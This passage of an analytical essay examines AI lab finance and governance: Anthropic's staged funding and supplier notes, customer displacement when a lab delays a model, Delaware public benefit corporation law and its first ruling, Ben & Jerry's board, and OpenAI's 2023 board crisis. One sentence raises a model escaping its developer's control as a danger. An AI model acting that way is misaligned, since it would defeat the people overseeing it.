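Some of Anthropic's funding arrives in stages. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon invested $5 billion at once in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more to follow if milestones are met. A delay that lowers revenue can therefore also hold up the money that would have paid for the delay, and the lab may lose both in the same quarter. The companies blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't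 tell how close a delay would bring Anthropic to missing one.

Labs can also borrow from their suppliers. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a kind of IOU, instead of cash rent. The interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic used the whole amount, the interest at the lower rate would be over $900 million a quarter. This makes a delay easier to survive in the short run, because the lab needs less cash for rent, but the debt grows while the lab waits.

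Several of these companies are also shareholders. The buyers in November's private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Nearly all sell chips, memory or computing power to AI developers, and Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic explained in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the buyers' shares carry almost no voting rights. The buyers therefore cannot vote out a cautious director, but they can decide what terms to offer Anthropic when it next needs capacity or credit.

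Such investors may want different things from a lab than ordinary shareholders do. Weiss observes that large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups for strategic reasons, such as early access to new technology or a bigger market for their own products. A cloud company can profit from a lab's heavy use of its data centers even if its shares in the lab earn little. Weiss therefore doubts that capping investors' profits, as OpenAI once did, does much to restrain them. A cap might even make investors less patient, because people who can't share in a large future gain have less reason to accept a loss now, including one caused by stricter safety standards.

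Investors can press a lab most directly by making their money conditional on a change of legal form, a condition OpenAI accepted in its 2024 fundraising. The people who guard the mission must then either find the money elsewhere quickly or accept the change and perhaps lose some of their power to protect the mission. Weiss adds that an unusual structure can put investors off, so a lab that adopts one for the sake of safety may have to pay more for capital or raise less of it.

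There is no public evidence that a supplier has used one of these contracts to hurry an Anthropic release, and Anthropic has leverage too. Google, Amazon and Microsoft expect at least $276 billion from it and would gain little by driving it into default. The listing has also made Anthropic less dependent on any one of them, since it now has about eight times as much cash as Google's conditional $30 billion. Amodei said on the day of the listing that being in "a stronger financial position" strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing, according to NPR. That is plausible for a delay of a few months. For a long slowdown, the company would need its suppliers to renegotiate or its investors to put in more money, so their opinion of the delay would matter a great deal.

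### What if the customers go elsewhere?

Even if a lab can afford to delay a release, the delay may not make the world safer. Customers who can't get the lab's new model may use a rival's instead. If the rival has tested its model less, the lab has given up revenue only to shift the risk elsewhere. This displacement problem also arises with carbon taxes, when some factories move to countries that don't have them.

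A delay reduces harm while it lasts only if *d* × *r* is less than 1, where *d* is the share of the withheld use that moves to a rival and *r* is the harm the rival's model does per use, divided by the harm the untested model would have done per use. If the rival's model is one and a half times as harmful and 80% of the use moves, the product is 1.2, and the delay increases harm by 20%. If only half of the use moves, the product is 0.75, and harm falls by 25%.

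Displacement therefore matters most for a lab in the middle of the pack, where several rivals sell something just as good and *d* is close to 1. If a lab is well ahead, nobody else can offer what it is holding back, so most of the dangerous use doesn't happen until a rival catches up. Displacement also depends on the kind of danger. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack can try another company's model. But if the worry is that one particular model may escape its developer's control, keeping it switched off removes that danger, at least until somebody builds another like it.

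Displacement can also strengthen rivals in the longer run. The $4.0 billion that Anthropic loses in the worked example could become a rival's income and help pay for its next model. Rivals could gain computing power too. If Anthropic ended its deal with SpaceX, SpaceX could train Grok on the same machines.

It is hard to say how quickly customers would move to a competitor. OpenAI's growth jumped from 18% in the second quarter to almost 50% in the third, which Bloomberg's reporters credited to its new models, large price cuts and work on AI agents. Anthropic's growth fell, but its share of the two companies' combined revenue was about 63% in both quarters. Anthropic had stopped gaining share but had not yet lost any. The market was growing fast enough for both companies to sell much more. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it covers only one quarter and the companies calculate their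 figures differently, but it gives some reason to think that *d* is below 1 for a short delay.

### Can caution change what rivals do?

The arithmetic above assumes that rivals carry on as before. Defenders of the safety-minded lab dispute this, and much of their case depends on the assumption being wrong. If one lab's delay leads others to be more careful, the public can gain even if that lab loses all its customers.

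Safety research is the most direct route. Suppose the cautious lab's untested model would have caused 100 units of harm, and its rivals' products cause 600. The lab delays, most of its customers leave, and the harm from their use rises to 120, which raises the total from 700 to 720. Now suppose the lab used the delay to develop and publish a better test for dangerous behavior, and rivals' use of the test cuts all the remaining harm by 5%. The total falls to 684, lower than if the lab had never waited. A small improvement across the whole industry can prevent more harm than a large one at a single company. But the research has to result from the delay or from the lab's place at the frontier, and rivals have to use it.

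Setting an example is a weaker route, since rivals can copy the easy parts of a practice and leave the rest. For instance, a company can publish a safety framework like Anthropic's without holding back a product. Regulation is stronger, because customers can't switch to a less careful company to avoid a rule that binds every developer. Lawmakers may listen more to a successful lab than to a failed one, and the lab can show them that a precaution is practical by taking it first. It may also use its influence to ask for rules that suit its own business.

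Amodei says Anthropic has looked for a "middle way" between building too fast and leaving the technology to others, possibly including authoritarian governments. NPR reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also called the race "a bad thing" and asked for more caution. Yet each company can point to the other as a reason not to slow down alone, and Anthropic plans to slow development only as part of an industry-wide slowdown.

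That position makes financial sense. If all the labs agreed to slow down, customers couldn't switch to a faster one, so each lab would lose less money than if it slowed down alone. But the labs would still have to pay for their computers. Because the industry has signed contracts in the expectation of rapid growth, even a shared pause would be expensive if it lasted for years.

The reply also has a serious weakness. If a lab does good mainly by influencing others, and can influence them only from the frontier, then it can justify almost any release as necessary to stay there. The argument is more convincing when the lab says in advance what influence it expects to gain from a launch, and when outsiders can check later whether rivals changed anything.

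## Does public benefit corporation status let directors give up profit for safety?

A lab that can afford a delay still spends its shareholders' money on it, so its directors will want to know whether a shareholder could sue them. Both labs work in San Francisco, but their public benefit corporations (PBCs) were formed in Delaware. American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its directors' duties, so Delaware law governs the directors of both labs.

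### What could an ordinary board do?

Lawyers usually begin with *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a Michigan Supreme Court case from 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends out of Ford Motor Company's huge profits because he wanted to cut the price of cars and build a new plant. He said the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court ordered a dividend of about $19 million and declared that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit. But it refused to stop the new plant, because judges are not business experts.

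Delaware law similarly combines a strict duty with reluctant judges. The best-known statement of the duty comes from *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist, charged for very few advertisements. When eBay, a minority shareholder, started a competing site, the two men adopted a takeover defense against eBay, saying they wanted to protect craigslist's culture of public service. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for company disputes, struck the defense down because they had chosen a for-profit form and so had to run the company for its shareholders' benefit. The court did not tell them to charge for more advertisements, but eBay had not asked it to.

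Nathan Cook, a judge of the same court, reconciled the duty with the reluctance in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). He distinguished the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is how strictly a court checks whether they did it. The standard of conduct for an ordinary company is demanding. Directors must try to maximize its long-term value for shareholders, and they may consider other people "only instrumentally", as a means to that end.

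The standard of review is much more lenient. Courts judge most decisions under the business judgment rule, so they do not ask whether the directors chose well. A shareholder can overcome the rule by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent, which in company law means something close to reckless. Showing waste is another way, but it is harder still, because the company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave".

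Suppose an ordinary corporation holds back a finished AI model for three months of tests and loses $4 billion in sales. A shareholder who sued would have to explain why the delay was reckless, dishonest or a gift. The directors could present the worrying test results and list the lawsuits and lost customers they hoped to avoid. Even a plaintiff who proved carelessness would probably collect nothing, because Delaware allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for it, and most large companies' charters do.

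The board would have a weaker legal defense if it announced that it was delaying for the sake of humanity and that shareholders would be poorer for it even in the long run. Ford and the craigslist founders both got into legal trouble partly because they were this frank. A long delay is also harder to defend than a short one. Three months of testing can plausibly protect a company's reputation, but a board would struggle to find a business reason for shelving its best model forever.

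Some directors may not realize how much freedom they have. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to mean companies' tendency to drop social commitments under market pressure. They attribute this partly to directors' mistaken belief that they have a duty to maximize shareholder value. On Cook's account, directors do have that duty, at least over the long term, and are wrong mainly if they expect a court to enforce it closely. But a director who holds the mistaken belief may still vote against a delay, and a charter that includes a second goal could change that vote even if it had no effect in court.

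### When the company is up for sale

The law is stricter when directors sell control of a company. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 Delaware case, directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available in such a sale. Courts also examine the sale process more closely. Cook quoted Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who wrote that in this situation "dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered". Directors may not choose a lower bidder on the grounds that it would look after employees, customers or society better.

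Stavros Gadinis had this part of the law in mind when he argued that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's offer in 2022. He told Ortutay that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. His example may overstate the pressure on an ordinary board, because the *Revlon* duty applies only once the directors have decided to sell control. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, keep blocking a cash bid they considered too low. But their defense was about price. Directors who turned down a generous offer because they didn't trust the buyer to run a forum for public debate would have had a much harder case to make.

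A rule about sales can affect even a company that is not for sale, because its directors may act to prevent a hostile bid. Hart and Zingales considered a bidder that offers a high price because it plans to drop a company's costly ethical commitments. Small shareholders know that their own shares will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan tend to sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and drop the commitments themselves, which raises the share price and makes the company harder to buy. Anthropic's special share classes make a hostile bid unlikely, but a lab with ordinary shares would be exposed to this pressure.

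### What the statute requires

Delaware created the PBC in 2013, and its rules are in eight short sections of the Delaware Code under the heading *Public Benefit Corporations*. The benefit a PBC names in its charter can be "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people or interests other than the shareholders, so preventing harm from AI qualifies.

Directors must balance this benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The statute does not rank or weight these three interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, lists the same three and doesn't rank them either. For a frontier lab, nearly everyone could count as materially affected, and people's interests conflict. Delaying a model's release might spare some people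 a cyberattack but deprive others of a medicine the model would have helped find. A board could therefore sincerely cite the public's interest to justify either an early release or a late one.

When directors make a balancing decision, the law treats them as having fulfilled their duties to the company and its shareholders if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook interpreted the last condition as the old test for waste.

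Owning shares does not by itself give a PBC's directors a conflict of interest, unless it would at an ordinary company. Founders who sit on a lab's board and own large stakes in it can therefore vote on whether to delay a model and will usually still count as legally disinterested. The rule protects them whether they vote to delay or to launch.

The statute also protects directors who fail to balance at all. Charters can normally excuse directors from damages for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Unless there is a conflict of interest, a PBC director's failure to balance counts as neither for this purpose, so the charter can excuse it. A company may write a stricter rule into its charter.

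At least once every two years, a PBC has to send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then reports the facts and assesses the company's success. Unless the charter or bylaws require it, the company doesn't have to make the statement public or have anyone outside check it. A listed company can hardly keep a statement secret once it has sent it to all its shareholders, but its directors are still judging the company by standards they chose. At an AI lab, they might count the safety tests completed, for instance, and leave out the models released despite bad results.

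A company can easily give up public benefit corporation status. The 2013 Delaware act that created the status gave some shareholders who objected to a change of status the right to have a court value their shares so that the company could buy them out, but the legislature removed the special rules on changing status in 2020. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, explain that a company can now drop the status as it would make most other charter changes, if the board approves and a simple majority of the shares votes in favor.

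### Who can take the directors to court?

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under the statute's express terms, directors owe no duty to the people who would receive the public benefit or suffer from the company's conduct. If a lab released a dangerous model against its staff's advice, someone the model harmed might sue over the injury under other laws, but could not sue the directors for balancing badly. State attorneys general obtained a stricter safety duty at OpenAI through their authority over its nonprofit. PBC law gives them no comparable power over a company that has never been a charity.

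The shareholders who sue must also own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares at a private PBC. At a listed one, they need 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

The $2 million alternative applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million, because it is less than 2% of the company's value. At a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, whereas $2 million is one share in every 500,000. Private companies have no such alternative, so a group of OpenAI shareholders would need about $25 billion in stock at the $1.25 trillion valuation of its autumn fundraising.

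Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier for a shareholder to challenge its directors. At the time, its employees held an average of about $44 million in equity each, so many could probably meet the threshold alone if enough of that equity was in issued shares. A safety charity could qualify if a donor gave it enough stock, but a plaintiff suing over a past decision must usually have owned shares when the directors made it.

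The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon were more pessimistic. They expected the shareholders with enough shares to sue to be mainly institutions, which are unlikely to demand that a company spend more on its mission because they have duties to their own investors. This objection still applies to private PBCs but is weaker for a listed company as large as Anthropic. Their other point applies to both kinds of company. A successful suit can at best win a court order, such as one telling the board to reconsider, and no damages, and few lawyers would take on a long case against a rich company for that alone.

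An investor could also use the same right to argue that the board had done too much for safety, because the balancing rule doesn't reserve it for shareholders who care about the mission. The limits on lawsuits therefore protect the board whether investors think it is too cautious or too reckless.

### The first ruling

For thirteen years it was unclear how Delaware's courts would apply these rules. There was no direct case law until Cook's ruling on July 29, 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. (Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its listing.) The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and had run short of cash.

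MPower's existing loans required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of January 2025. Two investment funds had already lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its shares. On January 20, they offered it more money. The final deal let them convert their old loans into stock at $2.25 a share, although investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The funds' stake would rise to about 85%, reducing the other shareholders' stake from 74.5% to 15%. The funds also gained the right to appoint seven directors and veto major decisions.

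A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal in March. Shareholders with more than half the stock had written to the board to object and ask for a vote, but the company never held one. Some of them sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better price.

Cook dismissed the case. He held that the *Revlon* duty to get the best price does not bind a PBC's directors, because they cannot obey it and also balance three interests. He left open whether courts might still review the sale of a PBC more closely than its everyday decisions. He didn't need to decide that, because the plaintiffs had failed to show that the committee's decision fell outside the statute's protection. They had complained only about price, which was one of the three interests, and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform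 themselves about the other two.

The plaintiffs later argued that the directors had done no balancing, because nothing in the record showed any. Cook replied that the plaintiffs had to support that claim, and that they could have used shareholders' right to inspect the company's internal documents but had not. So the directors won without having to show that they had ever discussed the students MPower exists to serve.

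That is reassuring for a board whether or not it wants to delay a model. MPower's directors were unusual in needing money urgently, but a lab in financial trouble could be in the same position. If its financiers demanded control in exchange for a rescue, its directors could probably agree without fear of a lawsuit. The financiers would benefit too, because, as Cook noted, when the PBC statute protects the directors, shareholders cannot sue the other side of the deal for helping them breach their duties. The general protections available to ordinary companies may not cover the other side.

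The ruling also suggests how a better-prepared plaintiff might use the law. If a shareholder inspected the board's records after a release and found that the directors had never looked at the safety tests, Cook's reasoning implies that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the people affected and could lose the statute's protection. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. For a lab, following that advice would mean putting safety on the board's agenda, which has some value. But directors who read the test results, discussed them and released the model anyway would very likely keep the statute's protection.

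The ruling's reach is uncertain. It is a single decision by a trial judge, and Delaware's Supreme Court could disagree. No court appears to have decided yet whether a PBC may, or ever must, give up profit by withholding a product.

### What have other PBCs done?

With so little case law, the behavior of existing PBCs might be a better guide, but they are hard to study. In *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026), the Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship used public records in 13 jurisdictions to confirm close to 7,000 benefit corporations, a category that includes PBCs. It found no public list for Delaware, where it expected one of the largest groups. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note on the MPower case by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be, up from three in 2020.

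Publicly traded PBCs include the insurer Lemonade, the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the software company Veeva Systems. Veeva went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and became a PBC in 2021, so at least some public investors accept the form. Ortutay adds that shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives the board more power. Shareholders keep their votes but can no longer insist that their interests come first.

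There is less evidence that these companies give up much profit. Lemonade's stated purpose is to "harness technology and social impact" and become "the world's most loved insurance company". Fisch and Davidoff Solomon point out that it doesn't specify who should love the company. Lemonade gave $631,000 to charities in 2019, about 1% of its revenue. The sum was small, but generous for a company that had never made a profit, since large American companies give about 1% of their pretax profits. The two professors also found no noticeable difference in how the three PBCs listed in 2020 and other listed companies tied executives' pay to performance.

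A review of 13 PBC charters judged every stated purpose too vague to measure except MPower's, which was lending to students from low-income backgrounds. Anthropic's purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, would also count as vague. By that standard, a better purpose might commit a lab to releasing no model until an outside laboratory had tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Shareholders could check whether the lab kept that promise, but such an exact promise might be out of date within a year or two, and it would miss dangers nobody had foreseen. Even MPower's measurable purpose played no part in the lawsuit about the company's future.

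Studies of benefit reports are discouraging too. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite an early study in which 8% to 10% of benefit corporations complied with their states' reporting rules, and another that found a report on the website of only one of 697 Nevada companies. Many of these companies are probably tiny or inactive. Far more people will be watching for Anthropic's report, and missing the deadline would be embarrassing.

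Elon Musk set up one frontier lab, xAI, as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, but it dropped that status in May 2024. Its declared aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law required a yearly report and an outside assessment. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on a CNBC investigation, xAI never delivered the reports. It dropped the status quietly, and a year later Musk's own lawyer seemed unaware of the change.

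A month after giving up its benefit corporation status, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, and the promised pollution controls had not appeared when CNBC reported. It would be a mistake to blame the change of status, despite the timing. While still a benefit corporation, xAI had ignored its reporting duty without any visible penalty, and Memphis residents couldn't have enforced its promise about the environment. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is suing over the turbines under the Clean Air Act, a federal law covering companies of every legal form.

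Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is another common warning, but it is weaker evidence because it never became a PBC. It went public in 2015 with a B Corp certification from B Lab, a private nonprofit, and said it intended to become a PBC. After it reported losses, investors pressed for change. The board replaced the chief executive and cut 8% of the staff, and Etsy later gave up its certification. Nobody knows whether PBC status would have helped the board resist. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon think it would not have, because a PBC's shareholders can also vote directors out or sell their shares.

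None of these companies had to choose between its profits and protecting the public from a danger on the scale that AI labs describe. Warby Parker can treat its employees well and give away glasses without facing such a decision. The companies' record suggests that a company can easily adopt public benefit corporation status and then neglect it, but it is little evidence of what a board that took the status seriously could do.

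### How much does the status add?

The difference between the two forms depends on what the board wants to do.

| Decision by informed directors with no conflict | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model to protect the company's long-term reputation | Lawful | Lawful |
| Delay a model while admitting that shareholders will lose in the long run | Open to challenge | Lawful, unless it amounts to waste |
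| Accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer | Conflicts with the duty to seek the best price | Lawful, unless it amounts to waste |
| Release a model despite warnings, where no law forbids it | Lawful | Lawful |

Weiss's doubt about PBC status seems right for a delay of a few months, because an ordinary board could make the same decision and give a business reason. A PBC's directors, however, can give their real reason. That can matter inside a company, because a board that must describe every precaution as good for business may start to consider only the precautions that are.

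The status adds more when the cost is large and permanent, as when a board decides never to sell a model that would have earned a fortune, or has to choose which of two rivals should own the lab. An ordinary board would find it difficult to defend the expensive choice as good for shareholders. Anthropic gave similar extreme events as the reason for its unusual structure. Even in these cases, Delaware has narrowed the gap between public benefit corporations and ordinary ones. Since 2025 a law for all its corporations has limited lawsuits over deals that disinterested directors approved in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against MPower's committee under that law as well. Greco and Guarnera think the law may now protect the sale of an ordinary company too. It might not help ordinary directors who knowingly took less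 money for the world's sake, since a court could doubt that they had acted in good faith toward their shareholders.

The law lets directors be cautious, and for most decisions it already did without the PBC form. But the form provides no practical way to make unwilling directors careful. Shareholders elect and remove a PBC's directors just as they do an ordinary company's, unless the charter gives some of that power to someone else, as Anthropic's does through its special share classes.

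## What happened when mission-bound directors defied investors and management?

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found only three companies that raised money from profit-seeking investors and also let mission guardians override those investors for a cause likely to cost them a lot of money. The three are the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

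### Too little or too much

A company that appoints guardians believes that it should serve society as well as its investors and staff, and that directors chosen by investors won't do this reliably. It also has to believe that the guardians will, which is doubtful because they choose their own successors and answer to nobody. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". The company also can't pay guardians by results, as it can pay managers for raising profits, because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity.

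Most critics, including Weiss, expect guardians to do too little, giving way to financiers, founders or staff who own shares until the mission no longer affects what the company does.

Fried and Reiter add the opposite danger. Guardians don't bear the losses they cause, and the people who do can't remove the guardians. Guardians may therefore take a stand that is ruinous for investors and also sets back the cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". The arrangement has clearly failed only when both harms occur, since guardians exist to sacrifice some profit.

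A company can't easily shield the people who guard its mission from pressure and still be able to correct their mistakes, because anyone who can dismiss them for a mistake can also threaten to dismiss them for resisting. Anthropic's shareholders can end its Trust if a large enough majority agrees, which limits the damage the trustees could do but also makes them more likely to do too little.

### Ben & Jerry's

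The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, after the ice cream maker's shares had lost nearly half their peak value. To close the deal, Unilever accepted a Ben & Jerry's board on which nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations, while the board protected Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand.

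The board and Unilever kept their disputes private for about two decades. The board says its objections stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the license of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The directors considered sales in the occupied Palestinian territories inconsistent with the company's values. Zinger could hardly stop selling there while continuing to sell in Israel, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location.

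At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever very quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, and Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Both figures far exceed what Ben & Jerry's was worth. However, Unilever also published disappointing results that July. Its chief executive announced his departure in 2022, but Reuters linked this to a failed takeover bid and the arrival of an activist investor. The board's decision surely cost Unilever something, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

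When the directors acted, Zinger had a license that would run out at the end of 2022. He sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by making him the permanent owner of the business in Israel and the territories, operating under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and later $2 million a year for at least ten years for Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides were soon back in court over whether Unilever had kept these promises. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other independent directors, and the remaining independents resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging Magnum's changes, so a court may decide whether an owner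 can remove independent directors this way.

### What OpenAI's board could do

The directors at Ben & Jerry's had only part of the legal power over their company, while OpenAI's directors had all of it. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and controlled the for-profit arm that employed the staff and built the models. Microsoft owned 49% of that arm and had committed up to $13 billion, but it could not elect or dismiss any director. OpenAI had warned investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and told them its mission took precedence over profit.

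In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, and four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman sat on the board with Greg Brockman, its chair, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

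Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025. He was waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after a string of departures. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

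### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. They made Murati interim chief executive and gave Microsoft a few minutes' notice. In their public statement they wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Brockman resigned in protest.

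OpenAI's executives soon told the board that the company would not survive without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it could not be the directors' duty "to allow the company to die". According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure the board was not facing them.

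Toner's reply follows from OpenAI's documents. A nonprofit that exists to make AI safe has no duty to preserve a business that makes AI more dangerous. But to act on this, the directors would have needed good reason to think that OpenAI's collapse would make the world safer, when its researchers could continue their work at another company.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever didn't know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

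Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday the four directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. They told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join it, "together with colleagues", to lead a new AI research team. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had wanted to reassure customers and to keep the two men from starting a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported.

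Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's staff another place to work. On Monday, 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Many of them owned equity that would have become worthless if OpenAI collapsed. Sutskever and Murati also signed. Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal, and Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Altman had texted her to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she had answered, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

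The board gave in on Wednesday, November 22. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo was the only director who had dismissed Altman and stayed, and two new members joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. California Insider reported that at the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his terms for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval.

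### The directors' later explanations

In December 2023, Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The following May, she gave a fuller account of Altman's dismissal, saying that after years of innocent-sounding explanations from him, all four directors had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

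Fortune (2024) reported that she also described a dispute over her own board seat. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that judged Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her. The dispute over Altman was therefore partly about who would control the board.

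More details came out in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, a co-founder, accused its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission, and on May 18 the jury ruled against him. In recorded testimony, Toner said the reasons for Altman's dismissal included his lack of candor, "his resistance of board oversight", complaints from two of his senior managers and "his manipulation of board processes", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She had learned of ChatGPT's release only when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

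McCauley said Altman's behavior caused "repeated crisis events". Piedmont Exedra reported that she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist investors, but that the structure depended on management keeping the board informed. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

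These accounts are mostly about honesty and oversight. The clearest safety complaint concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, assumed this account was true and testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever had made a similar accusation in his memo, based on what Murati told him. Under questioning, he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review and that he had never asked Kwon, whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported.

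A board that is supposed to stop dangerous releases can't really separate honesty from safety, though. Independent directors learn test results from managers, so if they can't believe the chief executive, they can't do their job, even if every model so far has been harmless. This is the best argument that the dismissal served the mission, but it doesn't show what the same directors would have done about a profitable model with worrying test results.

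None of the main witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticized decision of their careers. Sutskever now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Altman and Nadella had obvious interests on the other side. Sutskever and Murati described Altman's conduct much as the ousted directors did, even though both had signed the letter to bring him back.

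### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are weak precedents

Self-appointed trustees and foundations control some large, successful companies with much less conflict. At Hershey, the American chocolate maker, a charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the voting power and appoints every director. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker. Both companies have public shareholders, so they seem to show that trustees and foundations can get along with investors.

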